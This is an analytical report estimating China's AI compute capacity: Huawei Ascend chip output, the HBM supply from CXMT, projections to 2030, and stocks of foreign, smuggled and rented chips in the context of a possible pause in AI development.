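Suppose a model has 80 billion parameters, stored in 80 gigabytes, and serves one user. Fetching all the parameters for each token takes 50 milliseconds at the 950PR's 1.6 terabytes per second, and 20 milliseconds at the 950DT's 4 terabytes per second. Each token also requires about 160 billion operations, which either chip can do in less than a fifth of a millisecond at peak speed. The 950PR can therefore generate at most 20 tokens a second and the 950DT 50, and both processors are idle more than 99% of the time. Serving many users together helps because one fetch of the parameters serves them all, but the chip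 must still fetch separate stored data for each conversation.

Memory bandwidth matters less for reading a prompt, because the chip can use each parameter it fetches for every token in the prompt. A 4,000-token prompt requires about 640 trillion operations, or 0.64 seconds of arithmetic, and both versions of the 950 would take about the same time to read it. Huawei therefore sells the 950PR for reading prompts, and a data center can pair it with 950DTs that generate the answers.

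Training falls between these cases. It processes large batches of text, so its main calculations also reuse each parameter many times. But the chip must also save and reload intermediate results and repeatedly update every parameter, which requires moving a lot of data for little arithmetic. Reinforcement learning adds to this load because the model must generate many long attempts at a task before learning from them. Patel and colleagues judged LPDDR unsuitable for training leading models this way and for serving models on a large scale. That is a commercial judgment about a market in which buyers might get something better. But during a pause, a Chinese laboratory with no alternative could still train on 950PRs, though it would need more chips or more time.

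The supply of LPDDR is much less of a problem. Yicai's *CXMT's USD4.3 Billion IPO Could Be Star Market's Second-Largest* (2026) reports that CXMT's version matches the published speed of mainstream flagship parts from Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron. Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's 2026 production includes 750,000 950PRs. If a wafer of LPDDR holds three times as much usable memory as a wafer of CXMT's HBM, the memory for those chips would take about 9,000 wafer starts a month, less than 3% of CXMT's capacity. Together, the 950PRs amount to 375,000 H100e, about three times the total for chips with domestic HBM. The HBM shortage therefore limits how useful China's chips are for generating text and training models more than it limits their total arithmetic.

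### Competition for CXMT's wafers

CXMT has a strong financial reason to keep making ordinary DRAM. A wafer of it yields more than three times as many bits as a wafer of HBM, and a worldwide shortage has made those bits highly profitable. CXMT's operating margin reached about 70% in the first quarter of 2026. *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (Zhang, 2026) reports third-quarter revenue of 118.7 billion yuan ($17.8 billion) for the company, seven times that of a year earlier. TrendForce expects DRAM to remain scarce through 2027, as I-Connect007 reported in August.

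CXMT's plans for the money from its stock market listing reflect these incentives. Of the 29.5 billion yuan it proposed to spend, 20.5 billion was for upgrading production lines and DRAM technology and 9 billion was for research. The prospectus does not mention HBM. Wang and colleagues still expect CXMT to shift wafers toward HBM because the government wants domestic AI chips, and state investors own more than 30% of the company.

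In an emergency the government could demand a much faster shift. Half of CXMT's capacity at the end of 2026 would be about 175,000 wafers a month. At the yields used above, that would produce 32 million stacks a year, enough for more than 6 million 950DTs. SMIC could supply processor dies for about that many from 20,000 wafer starts a month. CXMT could not convert this capacity quickly. In 2025, Patel and colleagues noted that it had not yet installed the equipment to convert ordinary DRAM lines to HBM, and foreign controls restrict some of the tools. Packaging companies such as JCET and Tongfu are adding capacity for drilling and stacking, so they could do some of the work. A two-year pause might give these companies time to convert a substantial part of the capacity, but training new staff while running new lines usually lowers yields.

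Chinese chip designers also compete for the available HBM. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei's share of CXMT's output will fall from 75% in 2026 to 65% in 2028 as Cambricon, Alibaba, Baidu and others expand. Even 75% may be too high, because Alibaba's T-Head and Cambricon were both testing CXMT's HBM3E by August 2026, and Alibaba is a major CXMT customer that owns nearly 4% of the company. Popa reports that Huawei, Cambricon and two other designers raised their AI chip prices by 20–50% in September as memory became more expensive. A smaller share for Huawei might hardly change China's total compute, though.

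### Huawei's HBM design

Huawei is also designing a new type of HBM and will present a paper on it at the International Solid-State Circuits Conference (ISSCC) in February 2027. The paper's title, given in Yicai Global's *Huawei, CXMT Challenge South Korean Rivals in Advanced Memory Chip Research*, describes a stack with 4,096 data connections, built-in memory controllers and five wafers joined by hybrid bonding, the method Huawei uses for its folded processors. TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026) reports that the connections are twice as dense as those in the HBM that Samsung and SK hynix now mass-produce.

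A wide connection would suit a company that cannot make very fast memory. A stack with 4,096 connections could match HBM3E's 1.2 terabytes per second even if each connection ran at 2.4 gigabits per second, a quarter of the usual speed. Moving the controllers into the stack could also free space on the processor die, which SMIC struggles to make large. The Chinese company YMTC already uses the bonding method for flash memory.

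As with the folded processors, however, a factory that bonds whole wafers cannot select the good dies before stacking them. If 90% of the dies on each wafer work, 59% of five-layer stacks will have no bad layer. That share falls to 17% if 70% of dies work, and to about 0.5% at the 35% that Wang and colleagues estimate for CXMT's current HBM dies. Spare circuits could make some faulty dies usable, but Huawei would still need much better wafers than CXMT seems able to make for HBM today.

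A conference paper can be based on a handful of working samples, so the one on Huawei's design is not evidence that a factory can produce the design by the million. The reporting does not establish how close the design is to commercial production. It may be related to the memory that Huawei already ships, but neither Yicai Global nor TechNode makes that connection. The paper should probably carry very little weight in estimates of China's output in 2027.

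### The forecast to 2030

Epoch AI estimates that if the expansion goes as Wang and colleagues expect, Huawei could make just under 1 million H100e in 2028 using only Chinese HBM, about 1% of Nvidia's output that year. Growth could then become much faster, because analysts expect CXMT to triple its total DRAM capacity by 2030, and the share devoted to HBM could rise above 30%. CXMT's HBM capacity might then be ten times its level at the end of 2026.

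Epoch AI also considers a more optimistic case in which all Chinese memory makers together start 2 million DRAM wafers a month by the end of 2030 and use 30% of them for HBM. Some estimates put that total at 1.4 million. In the optimistic case, Huawei would produce 12–18 million H100e in 2030, at least 13 times its output in 2026. Epoch AI calls the calculation very rough. It also depends on the Ascend 980 chip, whose specifications Huawei has not published. Epoch AI assumes that the 980 will do about twice as much arithmetic per gigabyte of memory as the 96-gigabyte 950DT.

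SMIC would also have to make enough processor dies to match the memory supply. At the illustrative yield for the Ascend 950, 20,000 wafer starts a month provide enough dies for about 3 million H100e a year. Reaching 12–18 million would take 80,000 to 120,000 wafer starts a month, or roughly 67,000 to 100,000 with the denser N+4 process, before any packaging losses. Better yields would lower these numbers. But SMIC probably has fewer than 40,000 advanced wafer starts a month today and uses many of them for phone processors. If China's memory makers did expand this fast, processor dies could again become the scarcest part.

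## How many finished AI chips Huawei and its Chinese rivals produce

Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will finish about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, with the combined peak speed of 880,000 Nvidia H100s. Chips with Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM) account for only about a seventh of that combined speed. The others use either foreign HBM, which Huawei may not be able to replace, or a slower memory that China can make in quantity. China's output during a pause would depend on which of these memory supplies lasted and whether chips with the slower memory were good enough for the work.

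### The Ascend range

Huawei plans to release a new Ascend generation every year. Xu (2025) promised at the company's September 2025 conference to double computing power with each generation and scheduled the Ascend 960 for the end of 2027 (*Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*). A year later, David Wang, another of Huawei's rotating chairmen, split the 960 into two versions and brought both forward. The 960DT is now due in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026).

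| Chip | Date | Peak 8-bit speed (trillion operations a second) | Memory (GB) | Bandwidth (TB/s) | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 910C | 2025 | about 790 (16-bit) | 128 | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| 950PR | early 2026 | 1,000 | 128 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| 950DT | late 2026 | 1,000 | 144 or 96 | 4 | 0.5 |
| 960DT | early 2027 | 2,000 | 288 | 8 | 1.0 |
| 960PR | third quarter of 2027 | 2,000 | – | – | 1.0 |
| 970 | 2028 | 4,000 | – | 14.4 | 2.0 |
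| 980 | 2029 | 8,000* | 384* | – | 4.0* |

The figures for the 950 and later chips come from Huawei or are derived from its figures, except those marked with an asterisk, which rest on Epoch AI's assumptions. The memory and bandwidth of the 960DT and the speed of the 970 come from the 2025 plan, so Huawei may have changed them.

Customers can receive slower chips than the table suggests. *ascend 910*, a page of specifications on Glenn Lockwood's website, lists the versions in Huawei's technical white paper. The fastest 950DT has 36 main processor cores, but the 950PR comes with 32 or 28, which lowers its speed to 919 or 804 trillion operations a second. These versions score 0.46 and 0.41 H100e instead of 0.5. Selling chips with fewer cores probably lets Huawei use dies with a few faulty cores, so SMIC can supply more usable dies than flawless ones.

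### Huawei's output in 2026

Epoch AI built its estimate from the memory available to Huawei, matching each supply to the chips that could use it.

| Chip | Memory | Chips | H100e (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| 910C | Foreign HBM acquired by the end of 2025 | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |
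| Total | | 1,500,000 | 880,000 |

The number of 950PRs comes from a Tom's Hardware report on Huawei's shipping plans, so half of the chips in the estimate are based on a company target. Epoch AI notes that its total agrees with a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million Ascends in 2026. This supports the estimate only modestly, because both numbers draw on Huawei's plans. If every 950PR had 28 cores, the total would fall by about 75,000 H100e.

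To estimate 910C production, Epoch AI started with the roughly 13 million foreign HBM stacks that Chinese companies bought before the US controls took effect, and assumed that Huawei received 80% of them, or 10.4 million. Huawei made about 300,000 of the 910B, which uses four stacks, and 610,000 of the 910C, which uses eight. If one package in five failed, making these chips used 7.6 million stacks. That would leave 2.8 million, enough for 280,000 more 910Cs at the same failure rate. Epoch AI added 150,000 chips because it thinks smuggled memory replaced some of the stockpile in 2025. It calls its smuggling estimates highly speculative.

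The 240,000 950DTs with Chinese HBM are also doubtful, since CXMT seems to be behind schedule. Huawei had promised the chip only for the last quarter of the year, which leaves little time to make that many. Even if Huawei finished none, the total would still be about 760,000 H100e.

The 950PRs matter much more to a forecast of what China can keep producing. If only the 950DTs with Chinese HBM count, Huawei's output in 2026 is about 120,000 H100e, or roughly what Nvidia makes in two days. Adding the 950PRs raises the total to 990,000 chips, equivalent to about 500,000 H100e, assuming that their processor dies and memory are both Chinese. The larger figure is a better guide to how much arithmetic China could add each year without foreign parts, and the smaller one to how many chips it could add that are well suited to training models and generating text.

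Huawei's terminology obscures this distinction, because Xu used the term "HBM" for the memory in both versions of the 950 and described the 950PR's slower memory as a low-cost kind. Anyone relying on these labels would count about 990,000 chips with Chinese HBM in 2026 instead of 240,000.

Processor dies seem to be easier for Huawei to get than high-bandwidth memory (HBM). *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Huawei was telling some customers to find their own HBM. Huawei would have little reason to do this if it had enough memory for the dies it wanted to sell. The practice also makes output harder to estimate, because a forecast based on Huawei's memory purchases would miss chips that use memory supplied by customers.

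### Why estimates of Huawei's output disagree

Estimates of Huawei's output in 2025 differ by a factor of four. Jeffrey Kessler, the US Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year. In September, Patel and colleagues estimated 805,000 and called a reported figure of 200,000 "significantly off the mark". The same month, sources told Bloomberg that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 Ascend 910C chips in 2026 and up to 1.6 million dies for the whole Ascend line.

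| Estimate | Year | What it counts | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| US officials | 2025 | Production capacity | at most 200,000 |
| Patel and colleagues | 2025 | Chips shipped | 805,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | Chips produced | 800,000 |
| Bloomberg's sources | 2026 | Dies | up to 1.6 million |
| Patel and colleagues | 2026 | 910Cs with Chinese HBM | 250,000–300,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | Chips with any memory | 1.5 million |

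Some of these figures are for dies and others are for finished chips, so they can't be compared directly. Bloomberg's 1.6 million dies would make at most 800,000 two-die chips, while Epoch AI's 1.5 million chips need about 3 million dies even if no package fails. Bloomberg's sources had therefore described much lower annual production than Epoch AI now expects, although the 950's smaller dies account for some of the difference.

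Dies can also go unused for a long time for lack of memory. Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei had enough dies for 1.2 to 1.5 million Ascends in 2025, but enough HBM for only 805,000. On these figures, an estimate of that year's output based on dies alone would have been at least 45% too high. Huawei could put the unused dies into the 910Cs it is finishing in 2026. Bloomberg's sources included dies already in inventory in their projections, so their figures do not show how many new dies SMIC would make.

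The low American figure is harder to explain. Kessler spoke of production capacity and may have meant only what Chinese factories could make on their own, while Patel and colleagues included chips with dies from TSMC. Kessler was also defending the effectiveness of the export controls he administered, and Patel and colleagues were arguing for tighter controls on memory.

Estimates of chip output can differ because of their yield assumptions, even when they agree on the supply of parts. Patel and colleagues calculated that 13 million HBM stacks were enough for 1.6 million 910Cs, which assumes eight stacks per chip and no losses. At the 80% packaging yield that Epoch AI assumes, the same memory is enough for 1.3 million.

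For 2026, the two groups expect similar numbers of chips with Chinese HBM, partly by coincidence. Patel and colleagues assumed 2 million stacks, with eight in each 910C. Epoch AI's 240,000 chips are 950DTs, which are slower and need only four stacks each, with more memory per stack. In computing power, Patel and colleagues' older forecast is 200,000–240,000 H100e, about twice Epoch AI's. Most of the remaining difference in the 2026 totals comes from the 950PR, which uses slower memory that Patel and colleagues left out of their forecast.

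Production and shipments can also differ because a chip finished in December may reach a customer the following year. Unsold stock is probably not a large part of the difference in 2026. The 910C had sold out in China by late August, according to *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* (Liang, 2026).

Huawei's deployment figures allow a rough check on production estimates. In September 2025, Xu said the company had installed more than 300 of its large systems, each of which links up to 384 910Cs. A year later the number had passed 1,000, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). A thousand full systems contain 384,000 chips. This is compatible with Epoch AI's estimate of 610,000 910Cs by the end of 2025 and several hundred thousand more in 2026, because many customers put the chips in smaller servers. It would be hard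 to reconcile with production of 200,000 Ascends of all kinds a year, unless Huawei had put nearly every 910C into one of these systems.

The higher estimates for 2025 therefore seem more credible. Analysts agree more about how Huawei's output compares with Nvidia's than about how many chips Huawei makes. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations estimated in December 2025 that Huawei would produce about 5% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 is just under 4%.

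### Cambricon, Alibaba and the other designers

Epoch AI assumes that Huawei makes about 80% of China's domestically designed AI compute. If that share holds in 2026, the other designers will add about 220,000 H100e, for a national total of 1.1 million. Tom's Hardware reported that Cambricon, the largest of Huawei's specialist rivals, has a target of 500,000 chips for 2026. If each chip were as fast as an Ascend 950, Cambricon alone would add a similar amount, about 250,000 H100e. But it may miss its target because it has reportedly had very low yields at SMIC.

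These companies add to China's total when they make chips that Huawei could not have made, either because their dies are made abroad or because they still have foreign HBM in storage. Epoch AI assumes that a fifth of the foreign HBM stockpile went to companies other than Huawei. That would be about 2.6 million stacks, enough for roughly 260,000 chips with as much memory as a 910C.

A designer that relies on Chinese factories mostly competes with Huawei for their capacity. MetaX, a Shanghai designer of graphics processors, is moving to those factories. It says its C600 went into mass production in May with an entirely domestic manufacturing process, according to *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026), a report in the state-run Global Times. This is progress toward self-sufficiency, but each C600 uses wafer and memory capacity that could have gone to another Chinese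 chip. Alibaba and Baidu are also expanding their own chip production, which will add to the competition.

Strong competition for memory pushed up the prices of Chinese AI chips in September 2026. Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000) for a 950DT card, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026), and the smaller designers MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX raised their prices too.

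When memory is the scarce part, moving it from Huawei to Cambricon changes the national total only if one company's chips do more arithmetic per gigabyte. Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 leaves a quarter of CXMT's HBM to companies other than Huawei. At the yields used for Huawei, that is enough for about 70,000 more chips like the 950DT, or 35,000 H100e, which would bring the total that all Chinese designers could make from Chinese HBM to about 155,000 H100e. The other designers make China's supply less dependent on one company's success, but they cannot increase it much while they share the same factories.

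### Nvidia's lead and the projections to 2030

Nvidia will make about four times as many chips as Huawei in 2026, and its average chip will be nearly seven times as fast, which gives Nvidia about 26 times as much total computing power. Even at the high end of Epoch AI's confidence interval for Huawei and the low end for Nvidia, Huawei's chips would provide only 6% as much computing power as Nvidia's.

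| Year | Huawei (H100e) | What the figure includes | Nvidia (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 880,000 | All memory | 23 million |
| 2026 | 120,000 | Chinese HBM only | 23 million |
| 2028 | about 1 million | Chinese HBM only | nearly 100 million |
| 2030 | 12–18 million | Chinese HBM only, optimistic case | – |

The projection for 2028 implies that Huawei's output of chips with Chinese HBM will grow about eightfold in two years, while Nvidia's total output grows fourfold. But for most of that time, Huawei would be using Chinese HBM to replace foreign memory. If Huawei had only Chinese HBM and stopped making chips with slower memory, its total output would hardly rise between 2026 and 2028.

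Epoch AI's breakdown shows that better memory production would close only part of Huawei's gap with Nvidia in computing power. In 2026 Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese factories supply to Huawei, and its chips do 2.7 times as much arithmetic per gigabyte, so it produces nearly 200 times as much computing power. By 2028 the difference in memory could shrink to 11-fold, but Nvidia's chips would then do about nine times as much arithmetic per gigabyte, so Nvidia would still produce about 100 times as much computing power. Huawei would do better in total memory bandwidth, which matters more for generating text, with about 3% of Nvidia's output.

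The 2030 range is much less certain. To reach it, Chinese companies would have to start 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026, and output would have to grow at least twelvefold between 2028 and 2030. If the Ascend 980 had twice as much memory as Epoch AI guesses, at the same speed, the same HBM would support only 6–9 million H100e. Even 18 million H100e would be less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

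### Why the projections could be too low

Forecasters have underestimated Huawei before by focusing on HBM. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected that Huawei could not make even 1 million Ascend chips in 2026 without more foreign HBM. Epoch AI now estimates about 1.5 million. The estimate is higher mainly because Huawei designed a chip around a type of memory that was easier to get.

Epoch AI left such chips out of its 2028 projection because it saw no sign that Huawei planned to keep making them. But Huawei's September roadmap includes a 960PR, whereas the 2025 version listed only a single 960, so the company may intend to continue the cheaper line. If it made 750,000 960PRs in 2028 with slower Chinese memory, they would add about 750,000 H100e, nearly as much as all its chips with Chinese HBM.

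Chinese HBM supply could also be larger than Epoch AI's model assumes, because a factory other than CXMT or XMC may make Huawei's own-brand memory. Smuggling could add more, but Epoch AI calculates that even ten times Huawei's domestic supply in 2028, an implausible amount, would raise Huawei's output to only 11% of Nvidia's.

The accelerated roadmap seems at first to be the best evidence that Huawei will exceed expectations. In its comparison, Epoch AI still lists the 960's large system for the end of 2027, and uses the Ascend 950 to calculate that Nvidia's best chip will be about 17.5 times as fast as Huawei's in 4-bit arithmetic next year. With the 960DT available early in the year, the gap would be about ninefold. *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs* (Shilov, 2026) also reports that the 960PR will have twice the expected 4-bit speed.

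But switching early to a fully equipped 960DT could reduce China's total computing power while HBM remains scarce, even though each chip is faster. SMIC will make the 950 and the 960 with the same process, so most of the improvement has to come from larger dies or more of them, and Huawei would get about half as many 960s as 950s from each processor wafer. The 960DT also needs 288 gigabytes of HBM, three times as much as the 950DT. With 288,000 gigabytes, Huawei could finish either 3,000 950DTs (about 1,500 H100e) or 1,000 960DTs (about 1,000 H100e).

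Huawei would be unlikely to bring forward a chip with so much memory unless it expected to obtain more HBM in 2027. However, it may plan to sell only a few at first. It cut the largest planned 960 system from 15,488 chips in the 2025 plan to 4,096 in the new one, which does not suggest that it expects a surplus.

Epoch AI's estimate of 1 million H100e for 2028 leaves out the other Chinese designers and chips without HBM. It assumes that Huawei gets 65% of CXMT's HBM and all of XMC's. If the other designers use the rest as efficiently, Chinese HBM would support about 1.5 million H100e. Adding 750,000 960PRs, which don't need HBM, brings the national total to about 2.2 million, or 2% of Nvidia's expected output. At the illustrative yields for the Ascend 950, SMIC and Hua Hong would have to start about 18,000 wafers a month for these chips, which seems achievable. If CXMT's expansion ran a year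 late, China would lose much of the 1.5 million H100e but could still make the 960PRs.

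## Foreign chips and components already in China

Huawei's output in 2026 still depends partly on foreign parts, and many of China's best AI chips are foreign too. Huawei can turn stockpiled foreign dies and memory into working chips after a pause has begun. The Nvidia chips that Chinese companies bought legally contain no lock that would stop them from running during a pause. Smuggled chips are just as useful, but nobody outside China knows how many there are, and Nvidia does not service them. Chinese companies also rent chips in other countries, whose governments could end that access.

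### Dies and memory in storage

Huawei's foreign parts came mainly from TSMC and Samsung. Patel and colleagues estimate that TSMC made more than 2.9 million Ascend dies for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer through which the dies reached Huawei. Samsung, which had struggled to sell its HBM to Western chipmakers, directly supplied 11.4 million of the 13 million foreign HBM stacks that China obtained. It shipped 7 million of those in the month between December 2, 2024, when the US announced its controls, and the date they took effect.

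An Ascend 910C needs two dies and eight 16-gigabyte stacks of memory, so the two stockpiles were enough for similar numbers of chips:

| Stockpile | Size | 910Cs with no losses | 910Cs if one package in five fails | Expected to run out (forecast of September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC dies | 2.9 million | 1.45 million | 1.16 million | By mid-2026 |
| Foreign HBM | 13 million stacks | 1.6 million | 1.3 million | End of 2025 |

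The memory seems to have lasted longer than Patel and colleagues expected. By Epoch AI's count, Huawei had made about 900,000 Ascends by the end of 2025. These used about 1.9 million dies, including packaging losses. TSMC's dies alone could have supplied all of them, with a million left for the 910Cs that Epoch AI expects in 2026, which need about 1.1 million. Huawei could therefore have met nearly all its needs for the 910 series without SMIC, and the dies and the memory would run out at about the same time, near the end of 2026.

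The memory may have run out sooner. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Aqib Zakaria's count for ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology and policy, uses Epoch AI production figures of 600,000 910Bs and 650,000 910Cs. Those chips would have used 9.5 million of the 10.4 million memory stacks that Epoch AI assigns to Huawei, leaving enough for only 90,000 more 910Cs. Epoch AI's later figures would leave enough for 280,000. Huawei reportedly advised some customers in November 2026 to find their own memory, which also suggests that little is left.

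TSMC's dies gave SMIC time to improve. At the illustrative yield of 14 good dies per wafer for a chip this large, SMIC would have needed about 207,000 wafers to make 2.9 million dies, or about ten months of production at a factory starting 20,000 wafers a month. Patel and colleagues believe that Huawei also got data center processors and network switches from TSMC and was stockpiling the switches. Huawei needs these parts to connect Ascends into clusters, and its stockpile of switches could last longer than its dies and memory.

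If a pause began in 2027, China would probably have few unassembled dies and little unused foreign memory, because most of these parts would already be in finished Ascend chips.

### Chips that China bought legally

Each time the United States tightened its controls, Nvidia designed a chip for China that stayed just within them. The A800 and H800 had slower connections between chips than the A100 and H100 but almost the same arithmetic speed. After the United States banned them in October 2023, Nvidia offered the H20, which has only about 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed but more memory. ChinaTalk gives these totals, mostly from Epoch AI's data:

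| Chip | Period of sale in China | Number | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 2020 to October 2022 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| Nvidia A800 | Late 2022 to October 2023 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
| Nvidia H800 | Late 2022 to October 2023 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| Nvidia H20 | 2024 to April 2025 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |
| AMD MI250X and MI308X | Various | 35,500 | 22,000 |
| Total | | 1,970,000 | 460,000 |

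The A100 figure is the least certain, because Nvidia sold that chip worldwide and Zakaria had to guess China's share. The H20 makes up three-quarters of the chips but only half of the total in H100 equivalents, although Zakaria thinks its memory may make it better than an H100 at generating text.

H20 sales stopped in April 2025, when the United States began requiring a license for them. The United States agreed to allow sales again in July, but the Chinese government then restricted imports. Much the same happened with the H200, a far more powerful chip that matches the H100 in arithmetic speed and has more memory. President Trump said in 2025 that he would allow sales to approved Chinese customers, and the United States eased its licensing policy in January 2026. ifeng's *H200流入中国 英伟达坦言相关营收占比不足1%* (2026) reports that Washington allowed each approved company to buy up to 100,000 H200s, but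 that ByteDance and Tencent had received only about 10,000 each by August.

Sales then rose briefly and stopped. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25. In November it said it had stopped shipping them and had no current plans to resume. The $2.4 billion was about 2% of Nvidia's $107.6 billion in data center revenue for the quarter. At $25,000 each, roughly the price of H100s in several smuggling cases, that would buy 96,000 H200s. Sales to China in the previous quarter were less than $890 million, enough for at most another 36,000 at the same price.

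AsiaOne also reports that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because the Chinese government had not approved large-scale imports. But at $25,000 each, 600,000 chips would cost $15 billion, more than four times what Nvidia reported selling to China over the two quarters. Nvidia or its distributors may still own most of them, or the number may be wrong. If the number is right, the chips in Hong Kong have more computing power than all the foreign chips that China had legally bought by the end of 2025. The Chinese government could let them in within days in an emergency, so they are effectively a reserve.

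Few people foresaw Beijing's refusal. Erich Grunewald, a researcher who has also estimated chip smuggling, forecast that H200s would supply about 60% of the compute China acquired in 2026 and Ascends about 25%. He expected a total of roughly 800,000 H100e, equivalent to 320,000 of Nvidia's B300s, including about 480,000 H200s and 200,000 H100e of Ascends. If China received about 100,000 H200s, they made up around 7% of its new compute, or about a third if the chips in Hong Kong are included. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei produced more than four times as much as he expected. China's total for the year, about 1.4 million H100e without the Hong Kong chips, is near the top of Grunewald's 90% range.

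### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. Every smuggled chip must leave a legitimate supply chain and then reach a buyer in China, so Epoch AI estimated the flow at both ends and combined the results.

For the first estimate, Epoch AI collected cases totaling about 282,000 H100e from indictments and news investigations. It reduced this number to allow for false allegations and chips that never arrived, then scaled the result up on the assumption that about a quarter of all diversion becomes public. The median estimate was 530,000 H100e.

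Nearly 90% of the 282,000 comes from two cases. In the first, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of hardware, which Epoch AI converts to 141,000 H100e, but the indictment explicitly describes only $510 million of it as reaching China. The second concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, although Nvidia's inventory of Megaspeed's sites found about 86,000. Epoch AI counts the difference as 111,000 H100e but allows that none of it may have gone to China. Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026) links to reports that Singapore has decided not to prosecute a Megaspeed executive and that American investigators are still investigating.

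Estimates of smuggling depend even more on the assumed detection rate than on these cases. Epoch AI considers rates from 10% to 80% plausible, and the lowest implies eight times as much smuggling as the highest. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, reviewed six months of government records and concluded that the cases it found almost certainly understate the true volume.

The second estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each sells. Journalists found between 70 and 100 sellers in 2024, and Epoch AI assumes that each handles between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. Epoch AI also adds some chips that buyers import themselves. This gives a median of 700,000 H100e, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million. The similar medians are reassuring, but the two estimates are not fully independent because they draw on some of the same cases.

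ChinaTalk estimates that the smuggled chips amount to 452,000 H100 equivalents, with a range of 194,000 to 1.3 million. It differs from Epoch AI more on the types of chips than on their number, which ChinaTalk puts at 378,000 and Epoch AI at 466,000. Epoch AI assumes that about half the chips smuggled in 2025 were Nvidia's newer Blackwells, each equivalent to about 2.5 H100s.

Customs records offer a partial check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarizes a September 2026 analysis of trade between China and Malaysia. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. At the prices in the Supermicro and H100 cases, the $3.2 billion gap would buy between 130,000 and 180,000 H100e. Some of the gap could come from innocent causes, such as differences in how the two countries classify or value servers, and some of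 the chips may be the same ones that appear in the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases. The gap therefore can't be added to the estimate, but it makes the lowest figures less likely, since this one route could account for about half of the 290,000 at the bottom of Epoch AI's range.

Epoch AI's estimate ends in 2025, when about 480,000 H100e entered China. Epoch AI thought looser export rules and the disruption of several large operations might reduce the flow in 2026. But the Chinese government limited H200s, so companies still had the same reason to buy on the gray market. Half of the 2025 volume, or 240,000 H100e, is a reasonable placeholder for 2026, but it is only a guess.

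### Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad

Rented chips may be the largest foreign source of compute. Zakaria estimates in ChinaTalk that at the end of 2025 Chinese companies had access to about 1.03 million H100e in foreign data centers (range 600,000 to 1.8 million). The largest part of this is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that the American company Oracle runs for ByteDance. Tencent and Alibaba also have projects in Southeast Asia. Zakaria knew the number of chips at only a few sites, so he estimated the rest from tender documents and news reports and used a multiplier to account for unreported sites. He asked the four major American cloud companies what share of their compute serves Chinese customers, and none would tell him.

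The delay in sending data over long distances seems unlikely to stop Chinese companies from using these chips for large training runs, though Zakaria cites it as a reason to doubt that they can. The chips in a training cluster need fast connections to each other, but the company can be anywhere as long as it can send its data and collect the finished model. Patel and colleagues report that ByteDance trained its Seed models in the United States on an American company's cloud. China's limits on sending data abroad are probably a greater obstacle, particularly for services that handle Chinese users' data.

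These chips are in other countries, and if those countries joined the pause, Chinese customers would lose access along with everyone else. The chips therefore do not belong in an estimate of what China could run on its own during a pause. Access is already becoming harder. On November 19, 2026, the United States began requiring licenses for advanced chips used in data centers that provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule also requires licenses for shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for many American-owned buyers.

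A long warning period could give Chinese companies time to train a model on rented chips abroad and transfer it to China before a pause began. They would then be able to keep running the model on whatever chips China had.

### China's total

Published estimates of China's total compute at the end of 2025 range from about 1 million to nearly 3 million H100e, largely because they count different things. ChinaTalk's supply-side estimate is about 2.8 million, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. It consists of 460,000 H100e of legal foreign chips, 452,000 of smuggled chips, 904,000 of Chinese-designed chips and 1.03 million of rented chips. The rented chips, more than a third of the total, are outside China.

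Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) says that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the same date. That is a little more than 1 million H100e out of a world total of about 20 million. Epoch AI's figure excludes smuggled chips, rented chips, and chips from Chinese designers other than Huawei. Excluding the same chips from ChinaTalk's count lowers it to 1.16 million, or 5.8% of the world total, which is close to Epoch AI's figure.

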